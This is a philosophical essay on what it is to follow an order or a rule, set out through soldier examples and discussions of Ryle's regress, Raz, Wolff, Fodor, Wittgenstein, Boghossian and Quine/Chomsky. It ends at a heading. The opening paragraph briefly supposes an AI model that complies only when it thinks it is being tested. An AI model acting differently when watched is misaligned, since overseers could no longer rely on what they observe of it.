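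A spy in the regiment is a harder case. He hates the army he has joined and fixes his bayonet on command only to protect his cover. Like the actor, he is pretending to be an obedient soldier. Unlike Evans, though, he uses the order to find out what to do, and he is probably more careful about it than anyone else in the line. He seems to follow the order without being loyal. On Jackson's account of the perfect actor, Ryle would tell the actor from the person he imitates by the wider setting of the behaviour, including how he acts in other situations. For the spy, that would include what he does when his own side contacts him. This wider behaviour affects how far the sergeant can rely on him, but it doesn't show that he failed to follow this morning's order. The same worry about reliability would apply to an AI model that complied only when it thought someone was testing it.

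### A slip of the hand

Evans wants the order for something else, so he isn't obeying it. A man can also want to obey and then do what the order requires by accident. Donald Davidson described a case of this kind in the 1970s. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish and his belief caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this deviant causation.

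A recruit on parade can also do what was ordered for another reason. Finch, who is nervous, has drawn his bayonet too early and is holding it loosely over the muzzle of his rifle. When the sergeant shouts "Fix bayonets", the noise makes Finch jump, and his hand slips and knocks the bayonet into place. Ryle can easily explain why Finch wasn't following the order. "Slope arms", shouted just as loudly, would also have made him jump and fix his bayonet, so what he did didn't depend on which order was given.

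But suppose that noise doesn't bother Finch and he instead dreads a bayonet charge. He understands the order and means to carry it out. He thinks a charge must be coming, his hand shakes, and the bayonet slips into place before he has begun to fix it. This time his behaviour did depend on the order, because he would have calmly sloped arms if the sergeant had shouted "Slope arms". He also represented the order correctly, his representation helped to cause the movement, and he wanted to obey. Yet he did not fix his bayonet obediently, because the shaking moved it into place and he did not really fix it.

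An obvious repair is to require that the thought of the order guide the movement, not merely set it off. Cole pushes harder if the catch sticks and leaves his bayonet alone if it is already on, whereas Finch's hand would have jerked the same way whatever the state of the catch. This requirement seems roughly right, but it is hard to make exact, and Davidson despaired of saying in general how a thought has to cause an action. A well-drilled movement may also be over before anyone could adjust it. The guidance may then have to come from earlier practice, which has given the soldier a ready movement that fits the order.

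### Because the sergeant said so

Dunn, Evans and Finch all did what the sergeant ordered, and in one sense they all did it because he ordered it. Joseph Raz (2007), in *Reasons*, notes that to call a fact an explanatory reason is to say that it is a reason why something happened. The order to slope arms explains, by way of Cole, why Dunn sloped arms when he did, so it is an explanatory reason. But it was not Dunn's own reason. If someone asked him in his own language why he did it, he would point at Cole.

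In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), Robert Paul Wolff says that to obey someone is to do what that person says because that person says so. Wolff wanted to know whether any state has a right to command, so he needed to separate obeying from other ways of going along with a command. Someone who hands his wallet to a gunman gives in to power without accepting that the gunman has a right to the money. Wolff remarks that we talk of cheating the tax office but not of cheating a thief. Citizens may also do what their government commands because they already had a duty to do it. And a command may merely make someone realise what he ought to do anyway, as a friend or his own conscience could have done.

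Suppose a sergeant shouts "Fix bayonets" and a private thinks, "Good idea, the enemy is close." The private understood the order, and it prompted him to fix his bayonet, but he treated it as a suggestion rather than obeying it. He would have done the same if the cook had suggested it.

Wolff's definition seems too narrow for following instructions in general. The man with the gun at his head follows the instruction to hand over his wallet. If the gunman had asked for his watch, he would have handed over his watch. He lets the gunman's words determine what he does, although he does not accept that the gunman has any right to instruct him. Wolff can reasonably keep the word "obedience" for people who accept an authority. But doing something because someone said to do it seems enough for following an instruction, even if the reason for complying is a threat. On this wider view, the spy and the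 gunman's victim both follow their instructions, while the private who took a hint does not.

*The Methods of Normativity* (Hass, 2017) sets out in detail a related distinction from Raz's legal philosophy. A person complies with a reason if he does what it requires for that reason, and merely conforms to it if he does what it requires for some other reason or for none. If a driver stops at a red light only because his passenger asks him to, he complies with the passenger's wish but merely conforms to the law. Most people conform to the law against murder every day, but not because of the law.

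Raz thinks conforming is enough for most purposes. If a friend needs help and gets it, the reason to help him has been satisfied, whatever the helper's motive. Raz compares reasons to the Michelin guide to Paris, which a visitor may use but does not have to. Hass argues that Raz's theory still needs compliance in the case of mandatory rules, since otherwise a rule would only restate reasons people already had. But Hass also mentions a simpler view, suggested by the philosopher Dan Goldstick, on which a rule of this kind requires compliance, but conformity is enough to satisfy it. Army orders seem to work this way. The man who fixed his bayonet for fun didn't follow the order, but he didn't break it either, so the sergeant has no grounds for punishing him.

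(The two can come apart the other way as well. Hass mentions a promise to look after someone out of love, which a person would break by doing it only because he had promised. A sergeant who ordered his men to be kind to a new recruit because they liked him would have the same difficulty. The more strictly they did it because he said so, the less they would be doing what he said.)

Raz also thought that an order does more than add one reason to the others. He called it an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act for certain other reasons. As Moore explains, we are free to weigh a friend's request or a threat against everything else, but an order is supposed to stop the weighing. Kenneth Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that deliberation never requires such reasons. Following an order does not seem to depend on who is right about this. A soldier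 who weighs an order to fix his bayonet against the rain and his sore feet may be a worse soldier than one who doesn't weigh it at all, but if he decides that the order matters more and fixes his bayonet, he is following the order.

### Fixing bayonets in order to fight

Ryle's soldier may fix his bayonet because he wants to fight or because he was ordered to, and his reason affects when he will be ready to take it off. If there turns out to be no enemy, the soldier who wanted to fight can take it off, but the obedient one leaves it on until the sergeant says otherwise.

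A soldier who has both reasons is a problem for the idea of compliance, which Hass thinks is unworkable. As Hass understands Raz, complying with a rule requires a person to separate one set of reasons from all the others and act on that set alone. Hass doubts that anybody can do this, partly on grounds from the philosophy of art. Hass argues that a reader who considers only the metre of Kipling's "The White Man's Burden" and ignores its morals has failed to understand the poem.

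The poem shows that judgments of one kind can depend on judgments of another. It is less clear that it shows anything about a soldier on a quiet parade ground, who may have no reason to fix his bayonet except that the sergeant said so. Even if Hass is right, the argument counts only against obedience in which the order is the soldier's sole reason for acting. We can instead require that the order be one of the reasons he acted on. A man who goes to a party both to see his friends and because he promised to go has still kept his promise in the ordinary way.

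### Taking it as an order

Must someone who acts for this reason represent the order, and must he represent it as an order?

The best argument that Cole represents the order comes from cases where the sergeant never gave one. Suppose a bored private hides behind the guardroom and shouts "Fix bayonets" in a perfect imitation of the sergeant's voice. Cole fixes his bayonet and, if asked why, will say that the sergeant told him to. But the sergeant gave no order, so his order can't explain what Cole did. The explanation seems to be that Cole took the sergeant to have given one. Cole would have acted the same way on a real order, so it is natural to think that the same inner state explains his action when the order is real. This state counts as a representation because it is about an order, it can be wrong, and Cole relies on it in deciding what to do.

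A follower of Ryle could reply that a lock also opens to a good copy of its key, and nobody thinks that the lock has a false belief about the key. On this view, Cole is simply ready to respond to the sergeant's voice, and the private's voice was close enough. But unlike a lock, Cole says that he was mistaken when he hears about the trick, takes his bayonet off again, and listens more carefully the next time somebody shouts from behind the guardroom. Ryle's condition also includes what the soldier would have done if he had misheard the order, and a soldier who mishears an order does what he thinks he was ordered to do.

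On the other side, people seem to act on orders without thinking about them. Ryle points out that a careful driver may be ready for a donkey to bolt out of a side street even though the possibility has never occurred to him. He might also have thought of the donkey and not been ready for it. Cole can likewise be ready for any of the sergeant's orders without going over them in his head, and at his hundredth drill he probably doesn't think, "This is an order from a man who is entitled to give it." Small children are even better evidence, since a child of two may come because her father says "Come here", long before she has any idea of what an order is or who has a right to give one. If following an instruction required that idea, it would be hard to see how anyone could learn to do it.

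The donkey example shows only that the driver can be ready for a donkey he has never thought of. He still has to see the donkey when it appears. Likewise, Cole need not think of an order before the sergeant gives it, but he has to take it in when it comes. The example of the child is more convincing, and it shows that "representing the order as an order" should not be taken to mean having the concept of an order. It may be enough that she takes in what her father wants her to do and lets that determine what she does.

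This would also explain why Evans isn't following the order. When the sergeant shouts "Slope arms", Evans and Cole may have the same information in their heads, that the sergeant wants them to slope arms. Cole uses it to decide what to do, while Evans uses it to predict what Cole will do. Adding a label to Evans's representation to mark the shout as an order would change nothing, since he already knows it is one. If the difference lies in how each man uses what he has heard, Ryle's followers can accept it too, because it shows in what the two men would do if Cole rebelled. They will still deny that either man needs an inner representation to use what he has heard, but to defend that denial they need a better account of the private behind the guardroom than the comparison with a lock.

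## The regress argument against consulting an inner rule

Ryle's followers have a general reason for doubting that Cole needs an inner representation. If following an instruction always meant consulting a rule inside one's head, then consulting that rule would require another rule, and so on, and nobody would ever act. Ryle used a short version of this argument against the idea that a soldier obeys by giving himself orders. He gives the full version in chapter II of *The Concept of Mind*, where he directs it at what he calls the intellectualist legend. According to the legend, a person who does something intelligently first considers a rule about how to do it and then puts the rule into practice. On this view, a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he cooks, and a chess player must run through the rules and tactical maxims before he moves.

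Ryle agrees that people sometimes do this. A chess player may well need time to plan. But Ryle denies that every intelligent act needs such a preliminary. One of his reasons is that a witty man cannot say what rules he makes jokes by. This is not decisive, since the man might have rules that he can't put into words. Ryle's "crucial objection" is the regress, which runs as follows:

1. To do anything intelligently, a person must first consider a rule about how to do it, and must consider it intelligently.
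2. Considering a rule is itself something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. So before considering the rule, he must intelligently consider a rule about how to consider rules, and before that another, without end.
4. Nobody can get through an endless series of preliminaries, but people do act intelligently, so the first claim is false.

The words "and must consider it intelligently" are essential to the argument. According to the legend, an act is intelligent only because the planning before it was intelligent, so stupid planning could not make an act intelligent.

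Ryle's argument is about intelligence, and a man can obey an order stupidly, but the argument is easy to adapt. Suppose that following any instruction requires consulting an inner rule for how to follow it. If consulting a rule also means following an instruction ("look up the rule and apply it"), the soldier again has to consult infinitely many rules before he can fix his bayonet.

### Choosing a rule and applying it

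The example of a soldier illustrates two problems with the legend. Suppose Cole has memorized a book of a thousand standing orders, and an officer walks towards him. Cole needs to think of the order about saluting and not the one about boiling potatoes. Ryle similarly asks why a hero who is about to rescue a drowning man thinks of a moral rule and not a cooking recipe. The army could add an order, "When an officer approaches, turn to the page on saluting", but Cole would have to think of that order at the right moment too.

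Suppose a soldier thinks of the right order, which is to salute every officer he meets. He still has to apply it, and the man coming towards him is wearing a raincoat that hides any badges. The army could issue an order about raincoats, but that order wouldn't cover a man wrapped in a blanket. Ryle argues that a rule is always general to some extent, so it cannot fit every detail of the situation in which someone has to act. A soldier does not become a shrewd general just by accepting Clausewitz's principles of strategy, because he also has to be good at applying them.

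When a sergeant shouts an order, he makes most of the decisions for his men, but they still have to apply it. If he orders each man to fix his bayonet after the man on his left has done so, the man at the left end of the line, who has no one on his left, has to work out what to do.

In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant had noticed the problem about applying rules. Hlobil's *Intrinsic Responsibility for Rule-Following* quotes a passage in which Kant says that logic cannot give general instructions for deciding what falls under a rule, because those instructions would be further rules that need judgment to apply. Kant concluded that judgment is a special gift that people can exercise but cannot acquire from instruction. Ryle would probably have disliked talk of a special faculty, but he agrees that knowing how to apply rules cannot consist in accepting more rules.

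### The Tortoise and the pupil

Two other well-known regress arguments resemble Ryle's. In a short dialogue, Lewis Carroll (1895), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has Achilles write down two premises and a conclusion from Euclid:

- (A) If two things are both equal to a third, they are equal to one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are both equal to a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to one another.

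The Tortoise accepts the premises A and B, but asks Achilles to treat him as someone who does not accept that if A and B are true, the conclusion Z must be true. Achilles asks him to grant this too, and when the Tortoise agrees, Achilles writes it down as C. The Tortoise then asks why he must accept Z if he accepts A, B and C. Achilles adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then he needs E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps.

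The usual moral is that a rule for drawing conclusions from premises can't be just another premise. A private could raise the same problem for his sergeant. He agrees that privates must do whatever the sergeant orders, and that the sergeant has ordered him, a private, to fix his bayonet, but he asks why it follows that he must fix it. Reading him another regulation would not help, because he could accept that too and ask the same question.

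Ludwig Wittgenstein gives his version of the argument in sections 185 to 201 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher who has taught a pupil to write number series tells him to keep adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says that he is going on in the same way. The teacher could explain that "add 2" means writing the next number but one, but the pupil might interpret this explanation just as oddly. If every rule needed an interpretation to connect it with what people do, each interpretation would need another. Wittgenstein says that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that we show this grasp in practice when we follow the rule or go against it.

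The three arguments raise different problems. In Ryle's, a person has so much to do first that he can never begin. Carroll's Tortoise accepts each new premise Achilles writes down, but none of them forces him to accept Z. Wittgenstein's pupil writes without hesitating, but nothing anyone has told him seems to settle which numbers he ought to write.

This affects what would count as an answer. An example of a machine that carries out instructions without thinking about them would answer Ryle's regress, because the machine does begin to act. But it would not explain why the Tortoise must accept Z. And if the machine had only reached 1000, the example would not by itself settle whether the machine was adding 2 or following the pupil's rule.

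### Using knowledge without a further act

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. Ryle's regress argument would refute this view if it worked, so they try to show that it doesn't. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, sets out their reply and answers it.

On Stanley and Williamson's reading, Ryle needs the claims that anyone who does something knows how to do it, and that anyone who uses his knowledge that something is the case performs a separate act of contemplating it. They say that the first claim is false as it stands, because Hannah may digest her food without knowing how to digest food. It is more plausible if it covers only the kind of thing people do intentionally. But then Ryle gets a regress only if contemplating is also something people do intentionally, and must do whenever they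 use what they know. This seems false. They cite Carl Ginet, who observed that people can act on knowledge, such as the knowledge that there is a door in front of them, without formulating it out loud or in their minds. If Ryle said instead that contemplating just happens, as digestion does, it would take no know-how, and the regress would stop after one step.

Noë replies that digesting isn't something Hannah does, since her digestive system does it. He also thinks Ginet's observation shows only that people aren't conscious of formulating what they know. They might be contemplating it unconsciously, and unlike digestion, that could still be something they do.

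Noë seems right about Hannah, but Stanley and Williamson seem right about the door. When Cole leaves the guardroom, he uses his knowledge of where the door is, and there is no obvious reason to think that he also contemplates where it is, consciously or unconsciously. But this doesn't rescue the intellectualist legend, on which there is always a separate act of contemplation. Stanley and Williamson can still hold that know-how is knowledge of facts because they give up the idea that people have to consult these facts before acting. A defender of representation could similarly say that Cole knows what the sergeant ordered and acts on it without going over it first.

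### Machines that don't need to be told how

Jerry Fodor wanted to keep inner operations. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), quoted at length in Tanney's *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science* (2009), he described a model of how people decide what to do. A person considers what he believes he can do, works out the probable consequences of each option, ranks the consequences, and chooses on the basis of the ranking and the probabilities. Fodor thought that the mind must do this by computing with representations, so it needs something like an inner language. He thought that something like the model might be "empirically necessary" for human beings, but he did not claim that the word "rational" means acting in this way, and he allowed that angels might be rational by reflex.

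Fodor saw that the inner language seemed to lead to a regress. Suppose that to understand an English word, we have to represent in the inner language which things the word applies to. Then we would seem to need a second inner language to understand the first, and so on.

Fodor answers the regress argument by comparing the mind to a computer. A programmer writes instructions in a programming language, and the computer has to translate them into its machine language before it can carry them out. It doesn't have to translate the machine language, because engineers built the computer so that the formulas of that language correspond directly to its physical states and operations. Fodor thinks we are born with an inner language that works like this, so nobody has to learn it, and the regress stops.

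Daniel Dennett welcomed this idea in his review of Fodor's book. Many philosophers had worried that an inner message would need a little man in the head to understand it, and that he would need a smaller man in his own head. In a computer, Dennett says, "a command to dig goes straight to the shovel". He adds that the command really passes through a lot of switching machinery, and that it can help to think of the machinery's parts as subcontractors. This is harmless as long as each subcontractor has a simpler job than whoever employs him, and the last jobs are simple enough for a physical part to do.

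Suppose Cole's brain handled the order "Fix bayonets when I reach three" as follows. One part stores the number three, another recognises each number the sergeant calls, and a third compares the two and releases the movement when they match. The third part only has to detect whether two things are the same, which requires no information about bayonets or the sergeant. If we divided the work further, we would soon reach parts that only switch on and off, and nobody thinks a switch has to consult a rule.

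This is a good answer to the charge that consulting a rule would never end. A computer can fetch the right stored instruction without first considering which one is appropriate. Intelligent behaviour may also come from parts that are not intelligent, so an inner operation does not have to be intelligent in the way the legend required.

### Why not stop sooner?

Tanney thinks this misses the point. Ryle's argument shows that people can act intelligently without first deliberating or looking up a rule. Fodor and Dennett may have shown that mechanical inner operations need not go on forever, but this gives no reason to think that such operations are necessary. If a brain can simply be such that it obeys its inner language, there seems to be no reason why a person can't simply be such that he understands English after some training.

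Fodor had considered this question and agreed that explanation has to stop somewhere, but said that it should not stop with English, because people learn English but are born with the inner language. Tanney replies that this takes for granted what Fodor needs to prove, which is that one can learn a language only by means of another. Perhaps learning a language instead takes training, practice and an inborn ability to catch on to similarities.

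Tanney also questions whether we should look inside the head at all. An anthropologist from Mars who wanted to know why a penny can buy things should study banks and shops, not take the penny back to his laboratory. A penny needs a suitable size and weight to work in a gumball machine, and Tanney would presumably say that a soldier needs a suitable brain. But she thinks that studying the brain may explain the soldier's rational powers as poorly as studying the metal explains what the penny can buy.

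The comparison works for the meaning of "obey", since nobody could obey a sergeant without armies and ranks. It is less convincing as an account of how Cole manages to obey. Unlike a penny when prices change, Cole has to do something different when the order changes. The army's customs make "Slope arms" an order, but they do not explain how hearing it leads Cole to move his rifle to his shoulder. To explain that, we have to look at Cole himself, although we may not find any rules in him.

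### Tanney's dilemma

Tanney (2000), in *Playing the Rule-Following Game*, argues against the natural compromise of saying that people know the rules tacitly, without being able to state them or ever thinking of them. Explaining a person's rational abilities by his knowledge of certain norms leads to a dilemma. If he has to use this knowledge as people use rules, there is a regress. If he doesn't, the norms no longer work as norms, and it is pointless to say that he knows them.

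In her later paper, Tanney explains the second half of the dilemma with an example from baking. When she was very young, she put a cup of milk into a mixture for oatmeal cookies. A recipe that says to add a tablespoon could show a child who did this her mistake. People can misread a recipe, use it for the wrong dish, or ignore it, and these possibilities are part of what it is to be guided by one. But unless something breaks, a machine does whatever its built-in rules require. Tanney asks why anyone would build a machine to consult rules it is bound to obey, instead of just building it to behave correctly. She thinks that if anyone follows rules here, it is the designer, who decides what they mean and how to implement them.

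Her question has a practical answer, at least for the instructions a machine stores. We store a program in a computer so that we can replace it without rebuilding the machine. Soldiers have a similar need, because a sergeant often replaces one order with another. A recruit with a separate built-in mechanism for each order would be like Baker, who could carry out the five commands he had practised but none of the new ones. A recruit who can store any order he understands and then act on it can follow new orders too.

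But this argument supports storing the orders, not a rule for carrying them out. A computer's ability to read and run programs can be built into it, and a soldier's readiness to obey his sergeant could likewise be a disposition he has acquired. So Tanney's question is a good one to ask about the general rule of obedience, but it is much weaker when asked about a particular order, such as this morning's.

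### Following a rule blindly

Boghossian (2008), in *Epistemic Rules*, found a regress that does not depend on Ryle's claim about separate acts of considering. Suppose I decide to answer every email as soon as I get it. My intention is general and does not refer to the email that has just arrived. To act on it, I have to notice, however briefly, that I have just received this email, and conclude that I should answer it now. But drawing a conclusion is itself following a rule, roughly "from 'if C, do A' and C, conclude 'do A'". If I can follow a rule only by acting on an intention that contains it, I will need another intention to follow this rule, and another inference to act on that intention.

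Boghossian sets out the problem as five claims that cannot all be true:

1. People can follow rules.
2. To follow a rule is to act on one's acceptance of it.
3. To accept a rule is to have a state of mind, such as an intention, that represents what the rule requires in general.
4. To act on such a state, one has to infer what it requires in the present case.
5. To infer something is to follow a rule.

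Each claim looks plausible by itself. Boghossian finds the third the easiest to give up, which means that people must accept some rules without representing them. He thinks this is what Wittgenstein meant by "I obey the rule blindly". On the reading he associates with Kripke, Wittgenstein worried that we encounter a rule as a mere sign and have to give it a meaning. Boghossian thinks the worry goes deeper, because a rule with a perfectly clear meaning would still have to guide us in particular cases.

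Blind acceptance is hard to explain. Boghossian objects to the obvious suggestion that someone accepts a rule if he is disposed to do what it requires. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and the rules of logic apply to sentences so long that we would die before we had grasped them. Accepting a rule is also supposed to explain why someone is disposed to act on it, and a disposition can't explain itself. He doesn't think appealing to brain states helps, because a brain state that represented the rule would again need an inference to connect it with the case at hand, and one that did not represent it would be just another disposition. Finally, he considers Tyler Burge's suggestion to reject the fourth claim and accept as a basic fact that a general rule can be someone's reason for acting without an intervening inference. Boghossian says it is not obvious that this makes sense.

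Fodor has a reply to the regress argument that Boghossian may dismiss too quickly. A machine could go from "if C, do A" and C to "do A" because of its wiring, without following a rule for making this step. If so, the fifth claim is false of the machine. Boghossian would answer that the wiring is a disposition, and that the problems about mistakes and very long sentences remain. But these are problems about which rule the machine is following, like Wittgenstein's problem about the pupil, and they don't show that the machine has infinitely many things to do.

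Wright (2007), in *Rule-Following Without Reasons*, also concludes that we follow some rules blindly, but for a different reason. A chess player can work out whether he may castle in three steps. He starts from the rule that he may castle if his king and rook have not moved, the squares between them are empty, and no enemy piece attacks the king or any of those squares. He then sees on the board that these conditions are met, and concludes that he may castle. Somebody who had never heard of castling could still see that the squares were empty, so what the player knows about the rule is separate from what he sees on the board.

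Wright asks us to explain in the same way how someone applies the word "red". The rule would have to be "if a thing is such-and-such, you may call it red", and we can only replace "such-and-such" with "red". So only someone who could already tell which things were red could use the rule, and they wouldn't need it. In Wright's view, knowing the rule for "red" doesn't enable people to use the word correctly, because "the knowledge is the competence". He thinks people who follow a rule "blindly" have no further thought that serves as their reason, though they are still open to correction if they get it wrong. He doesn't think "blindly" just means "immediately", since people with good eyesight see many things immediately.

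Wright admits that his argument depends on the view that we often get our concepts by learning to use words, a view many philosophers of mind no longer share. Fodor could say that a child already has the concept of red in her inner language, and that she learns the English word by connecting it to that concept. But he would then have to explain how she applies the inner concept, and he would answer that she is built to do it. So Fodor and Wright both think that people apply some concepts without consulting anything, but they disagree about which ones. If the sergeant says "Fix bayonets when the red flag goes up", Cole may reason that the red flag has gone up and that it is therefore time to fix his bayonet, but he does not also have to infer that the flag is red.

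### Must Cole still represent the order?

The regress arguments refute the claim that following an instruction always requires consulting a rule first. But someone who believes in inner representation can make the weaker claim that a person who obeys an order must represent it. This claim does not require that representing the order be a separate act, or that it make the obedience intelligent.

Ryle's argument does not produce a regress when used against this weaker claim. The claim implies that Cole must represent the order to fix bayonets if he obeys it. This would lead to a regress only if he represented it by obeying another order, and usually there is no other order. A sergeant may sometimes shout "Listen!", but his men also hear and understand him when he doesn't. Cole can listen well or badly, but that would start a regress only if listening well required him to consult a rule about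 how to listen. The weaker claim does not include this requirement, which comes from the intellectualist legend.

Cole would also face a regress if he had to represent a second instruction in order to use the first. If he needed to tell himself "Do whatever the sergeant orders", he would need another instruction about how to use that one, and so on. A defender of representation should admit that at some point Cole just acts on what he has taken in. This fits the conditional we used for Ryle's soldier, "if the sergeant orders X, he does X". Cole can represent X, which changes with each order, without representing the conditional, which is just how he responds to orders. The small child who comes when her father calls probably doesn't represent a rule that she should do what he says, either.

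A more serious objection is about language. Cole must understand the words "fix bayonets". If understanding them means following the rules of English, and following any rule means representing it, then he must also represent the rules of English. These representations would need a meaning, and if they got it from further rules, he would have to represent those rules too, and so on without end. Boghossian discusses a regress like this in connection with Kripke. He avoids it by denying that people follow rules to give their inner symbols meaning, since an ordinary person has no access to such symbols and, for all he knows, may not have any.

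Limiting the claim to orders is simpler. Cole may have to represent the order to fix bayonets even if he follows some or all of the rules of English without representing them. But the claim is then no longer a general account of following instructions. A driver who keeps to the left may represent the rule about keeping left, or he may follow it as blindly as Wright thinks people follow the rule for "red", and we can't tell which from the regress.

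The regress also gives us no reason to believe the weaker claim. Hlobil argues that following a rule, rather than merely conforming to it, requires at least some "uptake" of the rule and of the case at hand, and that the two together must guide what the person does. He chose the word to leave open whether uptake involves representing the rule or only acquiring certain dispositions. The best argument that Cole represents his orders is still the case of the private who imitates the sergeant from behind the guardroom, and accepting it does not lead to a regress.

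## Representation as a cause of behaviour

Cole can represent an order without starting a regress, but that doesn't show that he must. The argument that he must goes back at least to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its representation of laws. He called this capacity a will. A dropped rifle needs no grasp of the law of gravity to fall as the law requires. A private who salutes because the regulations require it has some grasp of the regulations, and without it he might have walked past the officer.

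Kant also thought that a law is a command to us only because we can fail to do what it requires. An order to salute is a command to privates, who can fail to salute and sometimes do, but the law of gravity is not a command to a rifle, because a rifle cannot fail to fall when dropped.

Wittgenstein drew a similar contrast in the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933 and 1934. A teacher writes 1, 2, 3, 4 and asks a pupil to square the numbers, and the pupil writes 1, 4, 9, 16 underneath. His answers fit the rule of squaring, but they also fit any number of other rules, such as one that squares every number up to 4 and gives 7 for every number after that. If the pupil first wrote down the rule of squaring in algebra and worked out his answers from it, then his calculation involved that rule and none of the others. Wittgenstein's test is whether the symbol of the rule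 forms part of the calculation.

The test would exclude the rules about Tuesdays and wet weather, since neither is written on the card on which a soldier carries his orders. Wittgenstein adds that it doesn't matter whether a calculation takes place on paper or in the head, so a soldier who reads his orders off a card would pass as easily as one who has memorised them. The test therefore doesn't require anything inside the soldier that stands for the order. It also doesn't explain how he uses the card, and Wittgenstein's later example of a pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 shows how hard that is to explain.

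### Planets and drifting cars

Jerry Fodor turned the contrast into a claim about causes. In *The Language of Thought*, he argues that when an organism follows a rule, a representation of the rule is one of the causes of its behaviour. He is replying to an imagined critic who thinks that only articulate creatures follow rules, and only consciously. If psychologists may explain what animals do by rules that the animals follow unconsciously, the critic asks, why not explain the planets' orbits by saying that they follow Kepler's laws? A planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, as Kepler's first law requires, but no structure that encodes the law helps cause its motion.

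Tanney objects that the comparison is inapt, because Kepler's laws are not something anyone could follow. A recipe or a rule of logic is what Ryle called a performance rule, which people can break and which we use to tell good performances from bad ones. Nothing can break Kepler's laws, and even an astronomer who knows them by heart cannot follow them.

She is right about planets, and Kant would have agreed. But Fodor could have chosen a better example, such as a car with a badly aligned wheel that drifts left whenever its driver lets go of the steering wheel. The car conforms to the rule that cars keep left, a performance rule that drivers break every day. Nothing in the car encodes the rule, so Fodor's criterion correctly implies that the car is not following it.

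The criterion should also require that the representation affect the behaviour because of what it stands for. Suppose a recruit keeps a heavy drill manual in his breast pocket, and its weight happens to pull him into the posture the manual prescribes. A representation of the rule is then among the causes of his posture, but he isn't following the rule, because any book of the same weight would have had the same effect.

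With this amendment, Fodor's criterion is most convincing when there is a delay between the order and the act. Suppose on Monday the sergeant orders Cole to report to the armoury at six on Thursday evening, and then goes on leave. By Thursday the sound of the order is gone. If the order still affects where Cole goes, something must have preserved its influence for three days, and unless Cole made a note or has a friend to remind him, that something was in Cole. It must also be fairly detailed, or he would be just as likely to go to the cookhouse, or to arrive at seven.

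A follower of Ryle can say that on Monday Cole acquired a disposition to go to the armoury on Thursday. That is true, but Cole acquired more than that. If he hears on Wednesday that the armoury has moved, he will go to the new building. If a friend invites him to the cinema on Thursday, he will say that he is busy. If he then hears that the sergeant has cancelled the order, he will accept the invitation. We could list each of these as a separate disposition, but they all began at the same moment and will all end if he forgets the order. The simplest explanation is that he has kept a record of what the sergeant said and uses it in every case.

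### The Danish schoolboys

A grammatical rule is not given at one moment and carried out at a later one, so it is harder to tell whether anything has kept a record of it. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) asks us to imagine two grammars of English, one in the old Latin style and the other modern. They are extensionally equivalent, meaning that exactly the same infinite set of sentences is grammatical under both. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, and boys at another learn it from the second. All the boys end up sounding alike, and both grammars fit what every boy says, but each grammar guides only the boys who learned it.

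A rule fits behaviour if it truly describes the behaviour, and guides behaviour if it is a cause of it. In this strict sense, a rule guides someone only if they know the rule and can state it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers, but the only rules that guide these speakers are a few scraps they remember from school.

Noam Chomsky's linguistics required something between merely conforming to a rule and consciously following it. He held that native speakers have one particular grammar in mind, although they can't state it, and that the linguist's job is to find out which one. Quine accepts that speakers can conform to rules unconsciously, as falling bodies conform to the law of falling bodies. He also agrees that speakers must have acquired some general habit of building sentences, because they can produce infinitely many of them. But he is puzzled by the claim that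 they unconsciously prefer one grammar to another when both allow exactly the same sentences. He says the claim makes sense only if it is linked to what speakers are disposed to do in observable circumstances.

He gives the example of a sentence ABC, whose parts are AB and C on one grammar and A and BC on another. Asking native speakers which are the real parts would be no use, because we don't yet know what our question means. But he suggests that the answer might depend on which transformations of a sentence speakers accept. Linguists do use tests of this kind. In "The sergeant shouted an order, and the corporal did too", the word "did" replaces "shouted an order". English has no similar word that can replace "the sergeant shouted". This is some reason to think that English speakers group the verb with its object and not with its subject.

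Chomsky's reply, which he developed in *Reflections on Language* (1975) and *Rules and Representations* (1980), was that linguists face no special problem here. Every science has to choose between theories that fit the same observations. Astronomers have only the light from the sun's surface to go on, and they infer what reactions take place in its interior. If their theory explains the evidence better than its rivals do, nobody asks them for a further proof that the reactions are real. Chomsky also pointed to evidence beyond a speaker's own sentences. Any normal child can learn any human language, so a principle that we need in order to explain how children learn Japanese may tell us which grammar an English child has acquired. (To readers who disliked calling this "knowledge", he offered the word "cognize".)

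King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that this reply succeeded, and argues that it did not. Chomsky seems to have the stronger case on the question of evidence, since two grammars that agree about which sentences are acceptable can still support different predictions about how children learn or which ambiguities people notice. But the reply doesn't explain what it is for a grammar to guide someone. Chomsky warned that a grammar describes what a speaker knows and is not a model of how he produces sentences. If so, the best grammar of English might be true of English speakers even if no representation of its rules is a cause of what they say, and Fodor's criterion requires such a representation to be a cause.

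King favours a third approach, which comes from Michael Devitt. Devitt distinguishes the rules that describe the structure of sentences from the rules, if any, by which people process them. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, and anyone who plays legally has to respect them somehow, but they don't describe how a player looks for a move. Linguists can likewise study the structure of English and leave the question of how people process it to psychologists.

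### Searle's skier

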